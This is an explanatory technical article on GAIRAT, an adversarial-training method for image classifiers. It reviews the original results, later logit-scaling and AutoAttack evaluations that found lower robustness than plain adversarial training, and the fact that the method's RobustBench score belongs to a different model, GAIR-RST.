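# Later evaluations of GAIRAT and its place on the RobustBench leaderboard

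## What is GAIRAT, and how robust did its authors say it was?

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) trains image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make a model misclassify them. Jingfeng Zhang and five co-authors presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. It modifies standard adversarial training (AT), in which a network learns from adversarial examples instead of the original images and every example counts equally. GAIRAT gives more weight to the examples that an attack can get the network to misclassify in few steps.

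Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, reported that GAIRAT raised accuracy under attack by four to seven percentage points over standard adversarial training (AT) and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about one point. They tested it with a longer run of the same attack they had used in training. Other attacks, including the logit-scaling attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), give much lower figures. The 59.64% listed beside GAIRAT's name on the RobustBench leaderboard is for a different model, GAIR-RST.

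### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so a network receives it as 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker may raise or lower each number by at most ε (epsilon). Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.031, which is roughly 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so the altered picture looks the same to a person.

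A classifier turns the 3,072 numbers into ten raw scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower this loss, while an attacker adjusts only the image to raise it.

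Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way of doing that. It starts from the image, often with a little random noise added, and repeats one update:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Π[ x₍ₜ₎ + s · sign(∇ loss(x₍ₜ₎, y)) ]

Here y is the true class, and the gradient ∇ gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, the direction in which the loss rises. PGD moves every number by a fixed step s in that direction, and the projection Π pulls back any number that is now more than ε from its original value. PGD-20 does this 20 times. The model's robust accuracy under PGD-20 is the share of test images it still classifies correctly afterwards. Another attack may find adversarial examples that PGD-20 missed, so a robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack.

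Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put PGD inside the training loop. Their objective has one optimization nested in another, with θ standing for the network's parameters and δ for the change to the image:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding an altered version of each training image that gives the model a high loss. Ordinary training then works on the outer minimum by lowering the loss on those altered images. This procedure is adversarial training (AT), which is still the most widely used strategy for making models robust, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

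Mądry and colleagues also gave a reason to trust PGD as a test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients of the loss would not do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to a wide range of attacks. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

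A PGD score loses that wider meaning under gradient masking, where misleading gradients keep PGD from finding adversarial examples that exist within the limit. The model then looks more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference, concluded that seven depended on a form of masking, and broke six of those completely. AT, one of the two that did not depend on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, close to the figure originally reported. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists masking among the most common reasons that a defense looks effective and later breaks.

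### The argument for unequal weights

Zhang and colleagues begin by pointing out that ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, can learn all the ordinary CIFAR-10 training images but, under AT, not all the adversarial versions. They trained networks of several sizes for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, and the networks hardly reached zero error on the adversarial training data. Adding many more parameters helped only a little. A larger ε made the fit considerably worse, and at 16/255 ResNet-18 had trouble fitting even the unaltered training images. They attribute this to AT requiring the same answer across the whole neighborhood of each image, whose volume grows exponentially with the number of input values. Mądry and colleagues had already found that robust networks need far more capacity than ordinary ones.

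Zhang and colleagues argue that if capacity is scarce, training should use it on the images that shape the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer switches from one class to another. They call images near the boundary "attackable" and images far from it "guarded". As AT proceeds, more of the training set becomes guarded. *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with GAIRAT, plots the share of attackable images and shows it dropping rapidly after epoch 30. At about the same time, robust accuracy on the test images stops rising and begins to fall, a decline known as robust overfitting. Zhang and colleagues attribute this decline to the guarded majority, which they say overwhelms what the network could still learn from the attackable few. The evidence for that is mostly the timing, though, and the learning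 rate (the size of each parameter update) also drops at epoch 30.

Zhang and colleagues argue that AT needs explicit weights on training examples, and that these weights must come from somewhere other than the loss. Cross-entropy already gives difficult examples more influence, because a badly classified image has a large loss and changes the parameters more. They argue that AT weakens this effect because it trains the network to prevent adversarial examples with large losses, which makes the size of the loss a poor guide to which examples matter. They call this the "blocking effect".

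### How the algorithm sets the weights

GAIRAT bases its weights on the PGD attack it runs during training, which takes K steps on each image. Before each step, the algorithm checks whether the model still classifies the current version of the image correctly, and if so it adds one to a counter κ (kappa). An image that the model gets wrong before any attack has κ = 0, and one that it first gets wrong after the third step has κ = 3. If the model is still right when the last step begins, κ = K. The count is a rough measure of the image's distance from the decision boundary.

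The weight ω of an image is then

ω = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so ω lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as κ grows. The constant λ shifts the curve. At λ = +∞, every weight equals 1 and GAIRAT is the same as AT. In experiments on ResNet-18, smaller values of λ gave higher robust accuracy under PGD-20 but lower accuracy on unaltered images.

The main experiment uses K = 10 and λ = 0. With these settings, an image has a weight of about 0.98 at κ = 3, 0.5 at κ = 5, and about 0.00005 at κ = 10. GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, the small group of images used for one parameter update. If a batch holds two images with κ = 3 and eight with κ = 10, AT would give each image a tenth of the total weight, so the eight guarded images would get 80%. GAIRAT gives the two attackable images almost exactly half each. The other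 eight share about 0.02%, so they have almost no effect on that update.

A drop this steep does not follow from the geometric argument. Zhang and colleagues describe the formula as a heuristic and the best choice of weights as an open question. They also tried a straight line, 1 − κ/(K + 1), which gives an image with κ = 10 a weight of 0.09, and a sigmoid curve, which gives it about 0.007 when λ = 0. The tanh formula is also a sigmoid, but twice as steep. All these versions reduced accuracy on unaltered images by a similar amount, and the tanh version had the best robust accuracy, again measured with PGD-20.

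Early in training, κ carries little information because the classifier is still poor. GAIRAT therefore starts with a burn-in period in which all weights are equal, as in plain AT. In the main experiment, the burn-in lasts 60 of the 120 epochs. Longer burn-ins gave results closer to AT's, with a smaller gain in robustness and less loss of ordinary accuracy.

### The reported results

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-32-10, a large Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 alone. They ran each method five times with different random seeds. Training used PGD with 10 steps of size 0.007, and both training and testing used ε = 0.031. They tested the networks with PGD-20 and with PGD+, a stronger version that takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points. The table gives median accuracy in percent, with standard deviations, for the best saved copy of the network (the "best checkpoint")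 and the final copy.

| Method and checkpoint | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT, best | 86.92 ± 0.24 | 51.96 ± 0.21 | 51.28 ± 0.23 |
| GAIRAT, best | 85.75 ± 0.23 | 57.81 ± 0.54 | 55.61 ± 0.61 |
| AT, last | 86.62 ± 0.22 | 46.73 ± 0.08 | 46.08 ± 0.07 |
| GAIRAT, last | 85.49 ± 0.25 | 53.76 ± 0.49 | 50.32 ± 0.48 |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT leads by 5.85 points under PGD-20 and 4.33 under PGD+. At the last checkpoint, it leads by 7.03 and 4.24. These gaps are many times larger than the variation between seeds, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them. Zhang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its PGD-20 accuracy on the test images, which probably raises both methods' scores a little, but GAIRAT also leads at the last checkpoint, which involves no such choice. They saw the results as a challenge to the common belief that a model can become more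 robust only by losing much of its ordinary accuracy.

In the same table, however, a modest strengthening of the PGD attack, from PGD-20 to PGD+, removes part of GAIRAT's advantage. The change lowers AT's robust accuracy by about 0.7 points at either checkpoint, but lowers GAIRAT's by 2.2 points at the best checkpoint and 3.4 at the last. The claim that GAIRAT relieves robust overfitting also depends on the attack. Between the best and last checkpoints, AT loses 5.2 points and GAIRAT loses 4.1 under PGD-20, but under PGD+ GAIRAT shows no relief, losing 5.3 points compared with AT's 5.2.

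### The authors' own checks and warnings

Zhang and colleagues checked whether PGD had stopped too early. For each method, they randomly selected one best and one last checkpoint and attacked them with 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 steps. The results changed little with more steps, and they concluded that the attack had converged.

This rules out one kind of error but not gradient masking, because an attack that follows misleading gradients also converges with extra steps, but to a wrong answer. Testing for the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list requires different experiments, such as checking whether gradient-free attacks do better than gradient-based ones, or whether an attack with no limit on the size of its changes reaches 100% success.

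Zhang and colleagues reported a more troubling result in an appendix. They tested ResNet-18 models with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's C&W attack, which targets the gap between the true class and its strongest rival. Robust accuracy fell to "around 40%" for both GAIRAT and AT. They attributed this to training on PGD examples but testing with C&W, called it a common defect of defenses supported by experiments but not proofs, and left it for future work.

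The mismatch is real, but AT also trains on PGD examples, so the mismatch cannot explain why GAIRAT's score fell further. GAIRAT started from a higher PGD-20 score than AT and ended at about the same level. The figure "around 40%" is also too imprecise to show which method was ahead. The appendix gives no C&W figures for the larger WRN-32-10 networks, and the main table has no C&W column.

In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues write that GAIRAT defends very well against PGD but that "it cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks", citing the paper by Chen and colleagues. They add that no one should expect training against one attack to protect against every other. This retreats considerably from the hope of Mądry and colleagues that robustness to PGD would carry over to other gradient-based attacks. Without that carry-over, the 57.81% measures little beyond GAIRAT's robustness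 to PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues suggest including all known attacks in training as future work, and they took a step in that direction with GAIR-RST, whose training objective includes C&W examples.

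## What did the 2021 logit-scaling attack find?

In March 2021, Dorjan Hitaj, Giulio Pagnotta, Iacopo Masi and Luigi Mancini of Sapienza University of Rome posted a technical report, *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They trained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone and attacked it with a version of PGD that multiplies the logits by a constant α before the softmax. At α = 10, GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD-20 was 43.89%, about ten points below the figure Zhang and colleagues had published for it and about three below their figure for AT.

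### What multiplying the logits does

A classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Multiplying all ten logits by the same positive number α doesn't change their order, so the scaled model makes the same prediction as the original on every image. The two models therefore have the same adversarial examples, and an attacker with access to the model can use whatever α makes them easiest to find.

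The search does depend on α. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and that gradient depends on the softmax probabilities, which change with scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient for unscaled logits. With α included and the terms regrouped, it becomes

∇ loss = α (1 − p) Σᵢ qᵢ ∇(zᵢ − z₀)

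Here z₀ is the logit of the true class, p is the true class's probability after scaling, and the sum runs over the nine wrong classes. Each ∇(zᵢ − z₀) is the direction that most rapidly increases the logit of wrong class i relative to that of the true class. The share qᵢ is exp(αzᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(αzⱼ) over all nine wrong classes, and it sets how much weight class i's direction gets.

PGD uses only the sign of each entry in this gradient. The factor α(1 − p) is positive and identical for all 3,072 entries, so it doesn't affect the step unless it is so small that the computer rounds entries to zero. The step does depend on the shares, which change with α. When α is near 0, each wrong class has a share of about one ninth. When α is large, the wrong class with the highest logit has almost the entire share, and PGD moves in nearly the same direction as it would with the C&W attack's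 loss.

### GAIRAT's score fell while AT's rose

Hitaj and colleagues searched values of α from 0.01 to 100, where α = 1 is ordinary PGD. They tested GAIRAT, AT and friendly adversarial training (FAT). FAT, an earlier method from Zhang's group, stops the training attack when the model first misclassifies the example or a few steps later. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Attack | AT, α = 1 | FAT, α = 1 | GAIRAT, α = 1 | GAIRAT, α = 10 |
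|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 46.73 | 46.79 | 53.76 | 43.89 |
| PGD+ | 46.08 | 45.80 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

At α = 10, AT and FAT both scored higher than they had at α = 1.

Scaling the logits by 10 made PGD stronger against GAIRAT but weaker against AT and FAT. This difference matters more than the size of GAIRAT's drop, because GAIRAT would have kept its lead if all three methods had lost ten points. It means that the original comparison used an attack that was less suited to GAIRAT than to AT.

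A fairer comparison uses the α that lowers each model's accuracy more. GAIRAT originally led AT by seven points under PGD-20 and by 4.2 points under PGD+, but in this comparison it trails by 2.8 points under both.

The table has another sign that α = 1 was the wrong setting for GAIRAT. At α = 1, switching from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowers GAIRAT's robust accuracy by 3.44 points, far more than AT's, which suggests that many of GAIRAT's adversarial examples existed but were hard for PGD to find. At α = 10, the drop is only 0.62 points, so PGD-20 finds nearly all the adversarial examples that PGD+ does once the logits are scaled.

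### Does scaling restore lost gradients?

Hitaj and colleagues say the drop occurs because scaling restores gradients that PGD had lost. They trace the weakness to GAIRAT's weights, which rescale the loss on each training image and so bias the model toward some images.

PGD can fail when gradients are rounded to zero, and rescaling the logits can prevent this. Croce and Hein show both with a defended CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and others published in 2019. When they ran 100 steps of PGD on it at ε = 0.031, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and the attack achieved little. The model's logits were so far apart that p was practically 1, and the computer rounded the remaining gradient to zero. Rescaling the logits alone made the test much more accurate.

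Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the logits, whereas Croce and Hein divided them by factors of up to 1,000. On an image that the model still classifies correctly, multiplying spreads the logits further apart and pushes p, the predicted probability of the correct class, closer to 1. If GAIRAT's gradients had been vanishing in the usual way, multiplying by α = 10 should have weakened the attack.

Some evidence suggests that GAIRAT's gradients are unusual. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) compared the size of the cross-entropy gradients in several defenses and found that GAIRAT's were the smallest, which they say is why it holds up against PGD. But size alone cannot explain this, because PGD's step depends only on the gradient's signs, and shrinking a gradient doesn't change its signs unless it becomes zero.

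A more likely explanation is that scaling changes which wrong classes PGD pushes the input toward. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, its closest rival has 0.8, and the other eight classes have 0.5 each. At α = 1, the rival gets only about 14% of the push toward wrong classes, and the other eight get the remaining 86%, though none of them is close to overtaking the true class. At α = 10, the rival's share rises to about 72%.

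Scaling the logits can reverse the direction of a PGD step. Suppose that raising one of the image's 3,072 numbers brings the rival class's logit 2 units closer to the true class's and moves each of the other eight 1 unit further away. At α = 1, the combined effect is 0.14 × 2 − 0.86 × 1, or about −0.57, so PGD lowers the number. At α = 10, the effect is about +1.15, so PGD raises it. Only the second step helps the rival, which is the one class that could realistically overtake the true one.

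The same example shows why a larger α does not always help the attacker. At α = 100, the true class's probability is within a few billionths of 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that would lower the true class's logit then disappears. A model with wider gaps between its logits reaches that point at a smaller α, and Kanai and colleagues measured much wider logit margins for AT than for GAIRAT. So α = 10 could plausibly strengthen the attack on GAIRAT and weaken it on AT, which matches the results.

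If the problem is where PGD aims, it should also do well against GAIRAT with the original logits and the C&W loss, which targets only the highest-scoring wrong class. Kanai and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps with cross-entropy and with the C&W loss on Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Switching from cross-entropy to the C&W loss lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under attack from 62.9% to 44.4%, but AT's only from 55.1% to 54.0%. This is consistent with an aiming problem but does not settle the matter, because the C&W loss bypasses the softmax and would also get around vanished gradients. The better evidence against vanished gradients as the explanation is that Hitaj and colleagues had to scale the logits up.

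### Limits of the test

The figures for α = 1 are those Zhang and colleagues reported for their last checkpoints, whereas the GAIRAT figures for α = 10 come from the network that Hitaj and colleagues trained. Part of any difference could therefore come from the training rather than the attack. The training is unlikely to explain much of GAIRAT's ten-point fall, since Zhang and colleagues' own GAIRAT runs varied by only about half a point. It is a greater concern for the rise in AT's score, if that also compares two different networks.

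Hitaj and colleagues varied a single number, otherwise left PGD unchanged, and did not run AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. Their 43.27% is therefore only an upper limit on the robustness of the GAIRAT network they trained.

The abstract by Hitaj and colleagues is easy to misread because it contrasts their results with a different model's score. They write that "the original model" scores 59% under AutoAttack when trained with additional data, and then that their analysis "shows the opposite". The 59% belongs to GAIR-RST, which has a different training objective as well as the extra images. They attacked GAIRAT trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and a weakness in that model does not refute GAIR-RST's score. The abstract also gives the fall as 55% to 44%, but 55% matches neither of the starting figures in the table.

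GAIRAT still provides some protection. It kept more than 43% accuracy under the scaled attack, while an ordinary network with no adversarial training usually keeps close to 0% under PGD at this ε. But Hitaj and colleagues found that GAIRAT protects less well than AT, the simpler method it was supposed to improve.

### A later repeat

Kanai and colleagues repeated the test with α at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. They trained their own models and attacked the same ones at each scale, so differences between networks can't explain the results. The robust accuracy of both GAIRAT and MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning) tended to fall as α rose. MAIL is a related method that sets its weights by the gap between the true class's probability and the highest wrong one.

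The version of GAIRAT attacked in 2021 used less extreme weights than the one in the original main experiment. It set λ, the constant that shifts the weight curve, to 3 instead of 0, which gave even the most guarded images a weight of about 0.018 before normalization, compared with 0.00005. The weakness is evidently not limited to the most extreme weights.

Kanai and colleagues' repeat of the attack gives less support to the claim that GAIRAT is weaker than AT. On the smaller of their two CIFAR-10 networks, their own method, SOVR, had the lowest accuracy under the scaled attack, yet it was well ahead of GAIRAT under AutoAttack. SOVR's accuracy also did not consistently fall as α rose. They conclude that logit scaling is not the worst case for these models, and they suggest that the other methods scored higher than SOVR because they are highly robust to PGD. The scaled attack still uses PGD,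 so a model that does unusually well against PGD can keep some of that advantage at every α.

### Responses from GAIRAT's authors

Neither the May 2021 revision of the GAIRAT paper nor the authors' code page mentions the scaling attack. The revised conclusion makes a concession about other attacks, but it cites a paper from February 2021, a month before the report from Rome. Zhang and colleagues also ran PGD for up to 100 steps, but this check does not answer the objection because it left the scale of the logits unchanged.

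Zhang and colleagues write on the code page that they "welcome various attack methods". The trained model they offer for download there is GAIR-RST. Anyone who wants to attack the version trained only on CIFAR-10 has to train it first, as Hitaj and colleagues did.

Two of GAIRAT's six authors, Gang Niu and Bo Han, came closer to a reply in June 2021, when they co-wrote a paper on a different way of weighting examples. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) says that methods like GAIRAT can end up "even worse than no reweighting" when the test attack differs from the training attack. On ResNet-18, GAIRAT's accuracy was higher than AT's under PGD (56.29% against 51.16%) but lower under C&W (45.77% against 49.74%). The GAIRAT paper had attributed its weak C&W results to training with PGD examples. Gao and colleagues tested that explanation by using C&W examples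 in GAIRAT's training while keeping its weight formula, and its robustness to C&W still dropped.

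## How does GAIRAT score under AutoAttack, and what does its leaderboard entry measure?

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if none of them makes the model misclassify it. Three research groups used AutoAttack to test GAIRAT trained on CIFAR-10 alone. GAIRAT scored between 32.6% and 46.4%, lower than AT in every comparison. The 59.64% on the RobustBench leaderboard is also an AutoAttack score, but for GAIR-RST.

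### The four attacks

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because most papers tested new defenses with PGD alone, and PGD can fail if the tester picks a poor step size or if the cross-entropy loss is unsuited to the attack. AutoAttack uses the same preset settings for every model.

AutoAttack's first attack, APGD on cross-entropy, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It runs for 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best altered image so far. It still uses cross-entropy, so its result can depend on the scale of the logits.

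The second attack runs APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(true class's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator is the logit margin. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. If the true class has a logit of 1.0 and the next two classes have 0.8 and 0.5, the DLR is −0.2/0.5, or −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −2/5, which is also −0.4. The choice of scale that mattered so much in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* therefore doesn't affect this loss.

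AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, with a slightly different denominator, in attacks aimed at one chosen wrong class. It runs nine such attacks per image, one for each wrong class in CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein found that the targeted form lowered one defended model's robust accuracy to 37.29%, compared with 48.96% for the untargeted form.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a misclassification, and it succeeds if that change is within ε. It also tries nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect it. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the model's output scores closer to a misclassification, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It is usually the weakest of the four when gradients are informative.

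Different attacks can succeed on different images, so the combined score may be lower than the score under any single attack. It can also depend heavily on one attack. On a model with an unusual activation function, FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at 79.28%, its value on unaltered images. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

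Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models whose output involves no randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. An AutoAttack score is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense.

### How RobustBench ranks and checks models

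*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. On CIFAR-10 the usual perturbation limit is ε = 8/255. The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimization loop while classifying, because these features often obstruct attacks without adding much robustness. Entrants normally have to supply the trained network, and the organizers run AutoAttack on it.

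The organizers also look for signs that AutoAttack has overestimated a model's robustness. The software flags a model when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. A large drop suggests that the gradients were misleading. The model with the unusual activation function was flagged, and when the organizers ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the model's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

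Anyone may also submit results from an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defense. If it lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the lower score goes into the "best known robust accuracy" column, which determines the ranking. Sometimes the correction is tiny. According to RobustBench, an outside attack called MALT lowered the top model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard from 42.67% to 42.66%.

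Other corrections are larger, and AutoAttack does not always flag the models that need them. It did not flag the second-ranked CIFAR-10 model, which uses a defense called MeanSparse and has the highest AutoAttack score in the table, 75.28%. An adapted attack lowered that score to 73.10%.

### GAIRAT without extra data

Gao and colleagues and Kanai and colleagues each trained both AT and GAIRAT and tested them with AutoAttack. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) did the same in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100 (100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothing). The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

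| Dataset | Network | Source | AT | GAIRAT | GAIRAT minus AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Gao and colleagues | 48.57 | 32.57 | −16.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | Kanai and colleagues | 48.0 | 37.7 | −10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-32-10 | Gao and colleagues | 46.21 | 44.63 | −1.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | Kanai and colleagues | 51.9 | 41.8 | −10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | Yang and colleagues | 53.98 | 46.41 | −7.57 |
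| SVHN | ResNet-18 | Gao and colleagues | 47.84 | 38.74 | −9.10 |
| SVHN | PreActResNet-18 | Kanai and colleagues | 45.6 | 37.6 | −8.0 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | Yang and colleagues | 47.66 | 38.26 | −9.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | Kanai and colleagues | 23.7 | 19.8 | −3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | Yang and colleagues | 28.66 | 24.19 | −4.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | Yang and colleagues | 87.19 | 85.00 | −2.19 |

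GAIRAT is behind in all eleven rows. Random variation between training runs is not a plausible explanation. Kanai and colleagues trained each network three times, and on CIFAR-10 the standard deviation for GAIRAT was about one point or less, while the gaps were ten points. The three SVHN gaps are also similar, even though the groups used different training recipes.

Scores from different rows are hard to compare because the recipes differ. Gao and colleagues tested the networks at epoch 60 of 100. Kanai and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on the test images, which might not be GAIRAT's best checkpoint under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues averaged each network's parameters over training to reduce robust overfitting, which may partly explain their higher scores. But each group treated AT and GAIRAT the same way, so the gap between them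 within a row is informative.

Gao and colleagues report GAIRAT's score on WRN-32-10 as 44.63 ± 0.18 under both C&W and AutoAttack, which seems most likely to be a copying error. The two results are unlikely to match exactly, down to the standard deviation. On ResNet-18, GAIRAT's AutoAttack score was 13.2 points below its C&W score, and on WRN-32-10, AT's was six points below. If the mistake is in the AutoAttack column, GAIRAT's real score is presumably lower, and the reported gap of 1.58 points is too small. Either way, that gap is weak evidence that a larger network solves the problem, since the other two groups found gaps of 7.6 and 10.1 points on a network of similar size.

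On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT scores higher than AT under PGD-20 but lower under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues measured 67.27% for GAIRAT and 57.50% for AT under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT's accuracy fell by almost 21 points and AT's by 3.5. On SVHN, GAIRAT's accuracy fell by 32 points. On CIFAR-100, GAIRAT was already behind AT under PGD-20, at 30.55% against 32.27%.

### The leaderboard entry

RobustBench lists a WRN-28-10 network under the title of the GAIRAT paper, with 89.36% accuracy on unaltered images and 59.64% under AutoAttack. According to a note, the test used ε = 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The entry has no reliability flag, and its best known robust accuracy is also 59.64%, so the leaderboard records no stronger attack on this network.

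GAIRAT's entry ranks 31st in a 2024 copy of the leaderboard, which Carlini used as a test question for language models, and is marked as using extra training data. By April 2026 it had the same score but ranked 35th of 99, because four newer models had entered above it. The leader then, from a 2024 paper on scaling laws for robustness, had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It is a much larger network than GAIRAT's, and its training data included 300 million synthetic images.

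GAIR-RST does not appear in the leaderboard row, so a reader could easily take 59.64% as GAIRAT's own score. That figure is 13 points above GAIRAT's best CIFAR-10 score in the table of AutoAttack results. The difference comes from how Zhang and colleagues trained the model, which they describe in an appendix to the GAIRAT paper.

### What GAIR-RST does differently

GAIR-RST builds on robust self-training (RST), which Yair Carmon and colleagues published in 2019. They used an ordinary classifier to guess labels for unlabeled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, then added 500,000 of these pseudo-labeled images to the 50,000 labeled training images in CIFAR-10.

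For each image x with label y, RST minimizes an objective borrowed from an earlier defense called TRADES:

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x_PGD), f(x))

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second penalizes the model for changing its prediction when PGD alters the image. It measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant β balances the two terms.

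Zhang and colleagues split the second term between two attacks:

CE(f(x), y) + β · [ ω · KL(f(x_PGD), f(x)) + (1 − ω) · KL(f(x_CW), f(x)) ]

Here x_CW is a version of the image produced by the C&W attack, and ω comes from the same tanh formula as in GAIRAT. GAIRAT uses ω to weight each image relative to the others in its batch, whereas GAIR-RST uses it to divide the training on each image between its PGD and C&W versions.

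With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that the model misclassifies after three PGD steps gets a weight of about 0.98 on PGD and 0.02 on C&W. An image still classified correctly after all ten steps gets almost all its weight on C&W. GAIRAT would nearly drop this second image from the update, but GAIR-RST trains on it in full, because the PGD and C&W weights always sum to one and the cross-entropy term on the unaltered image is not weighted by ω.

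The low scores for GAIRAT and the higher score for GAIR-RST do not conflict, because the models were trained with different objectives, different adversarial examples and very different amounts of data. The data alone makes a large difference. On RobustBench, a TRADES model without extra data scores 53.08%, while Carmon and colleagues' model, which uses the TRADES objective with the extra images, scores 59.53% on a smaller network.

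Using the TRADES objective does not seem to be enough to stop GAIRAT's weights from lowering accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues also tested GAIR-TRADES, which adds the weights to TRADES but trains only on PGD examples, and it scored 63.32% under PGD-20, compared with 56.43% for plain TRADES. But when Gao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their own versions at epoch 60, GAIR-TRADES scored 35.29% on ResNet-18 and 37.82% on WRN-32-10, compared with 48.15% and 52.14% for TRADES. GAIR-RST has no such deficit relative to RST. The C&W examples, the weights that sum to one, and the extra data could each have helped, and these results do not separate their effects.

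### Does GAIR-RST show that reweighting works?

The closest comparison is with Carmon and colleagues' original RST model, since Zhang and colleagues trained GAIR-RST with the same extra images, architecture and training settings. GAIR-RST scored 59.64% under AutoAttack and RST scored 59.53%, a difference of 11 of the 10,000 test images. On unaltered images, GAIR-RST got 33 fewer right than RST.

GAIR-RST also had a slightly easier test. Croce and Hein attacked the RST model at ε = 8/255, or about 0.03137, while Zhang and colleagues attacked GAIR-RST at 0.031. GAIR-RST's accuracy falls by 29.7 points as ε goes from 0 to 0.031. If it kept falling at that average rate, it would lose roughly another 0.36 points by 8/255, which would put it at about 59.3%, slightly behind RST. Accuracy may not fall at a constant rate, but GAIR-RST would stay ahead only if the rate near 0.031 were less than a third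 of the average.

Even at the same ε, a gap of 0.11 points would be too small to interpret. Kanai and colleagues trained three TRADES models on the same WRN-28-10 architecture with a million synthetic images, and the models' AutoAttack scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Scores can also shift slightly without retraining. Yang and colleagues list Carmon and colleagues' model at 59.58% instead of 59.53%, but its accuracy on unaltered images is identical, so it is probably the same network.

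A larger and more reliable gap would still leave the cause unclear, because GAIR-RST adds both C&W examples and geometry-based weights to RST. The comparison in the appendix lacks the third model needed to separate their effects, one that mixes PGD and C&W examples in fixed proportions, such as half and half for every image. If GAIR-RST beat that model, the advantage would have to come from choosing the mixture according to κ.

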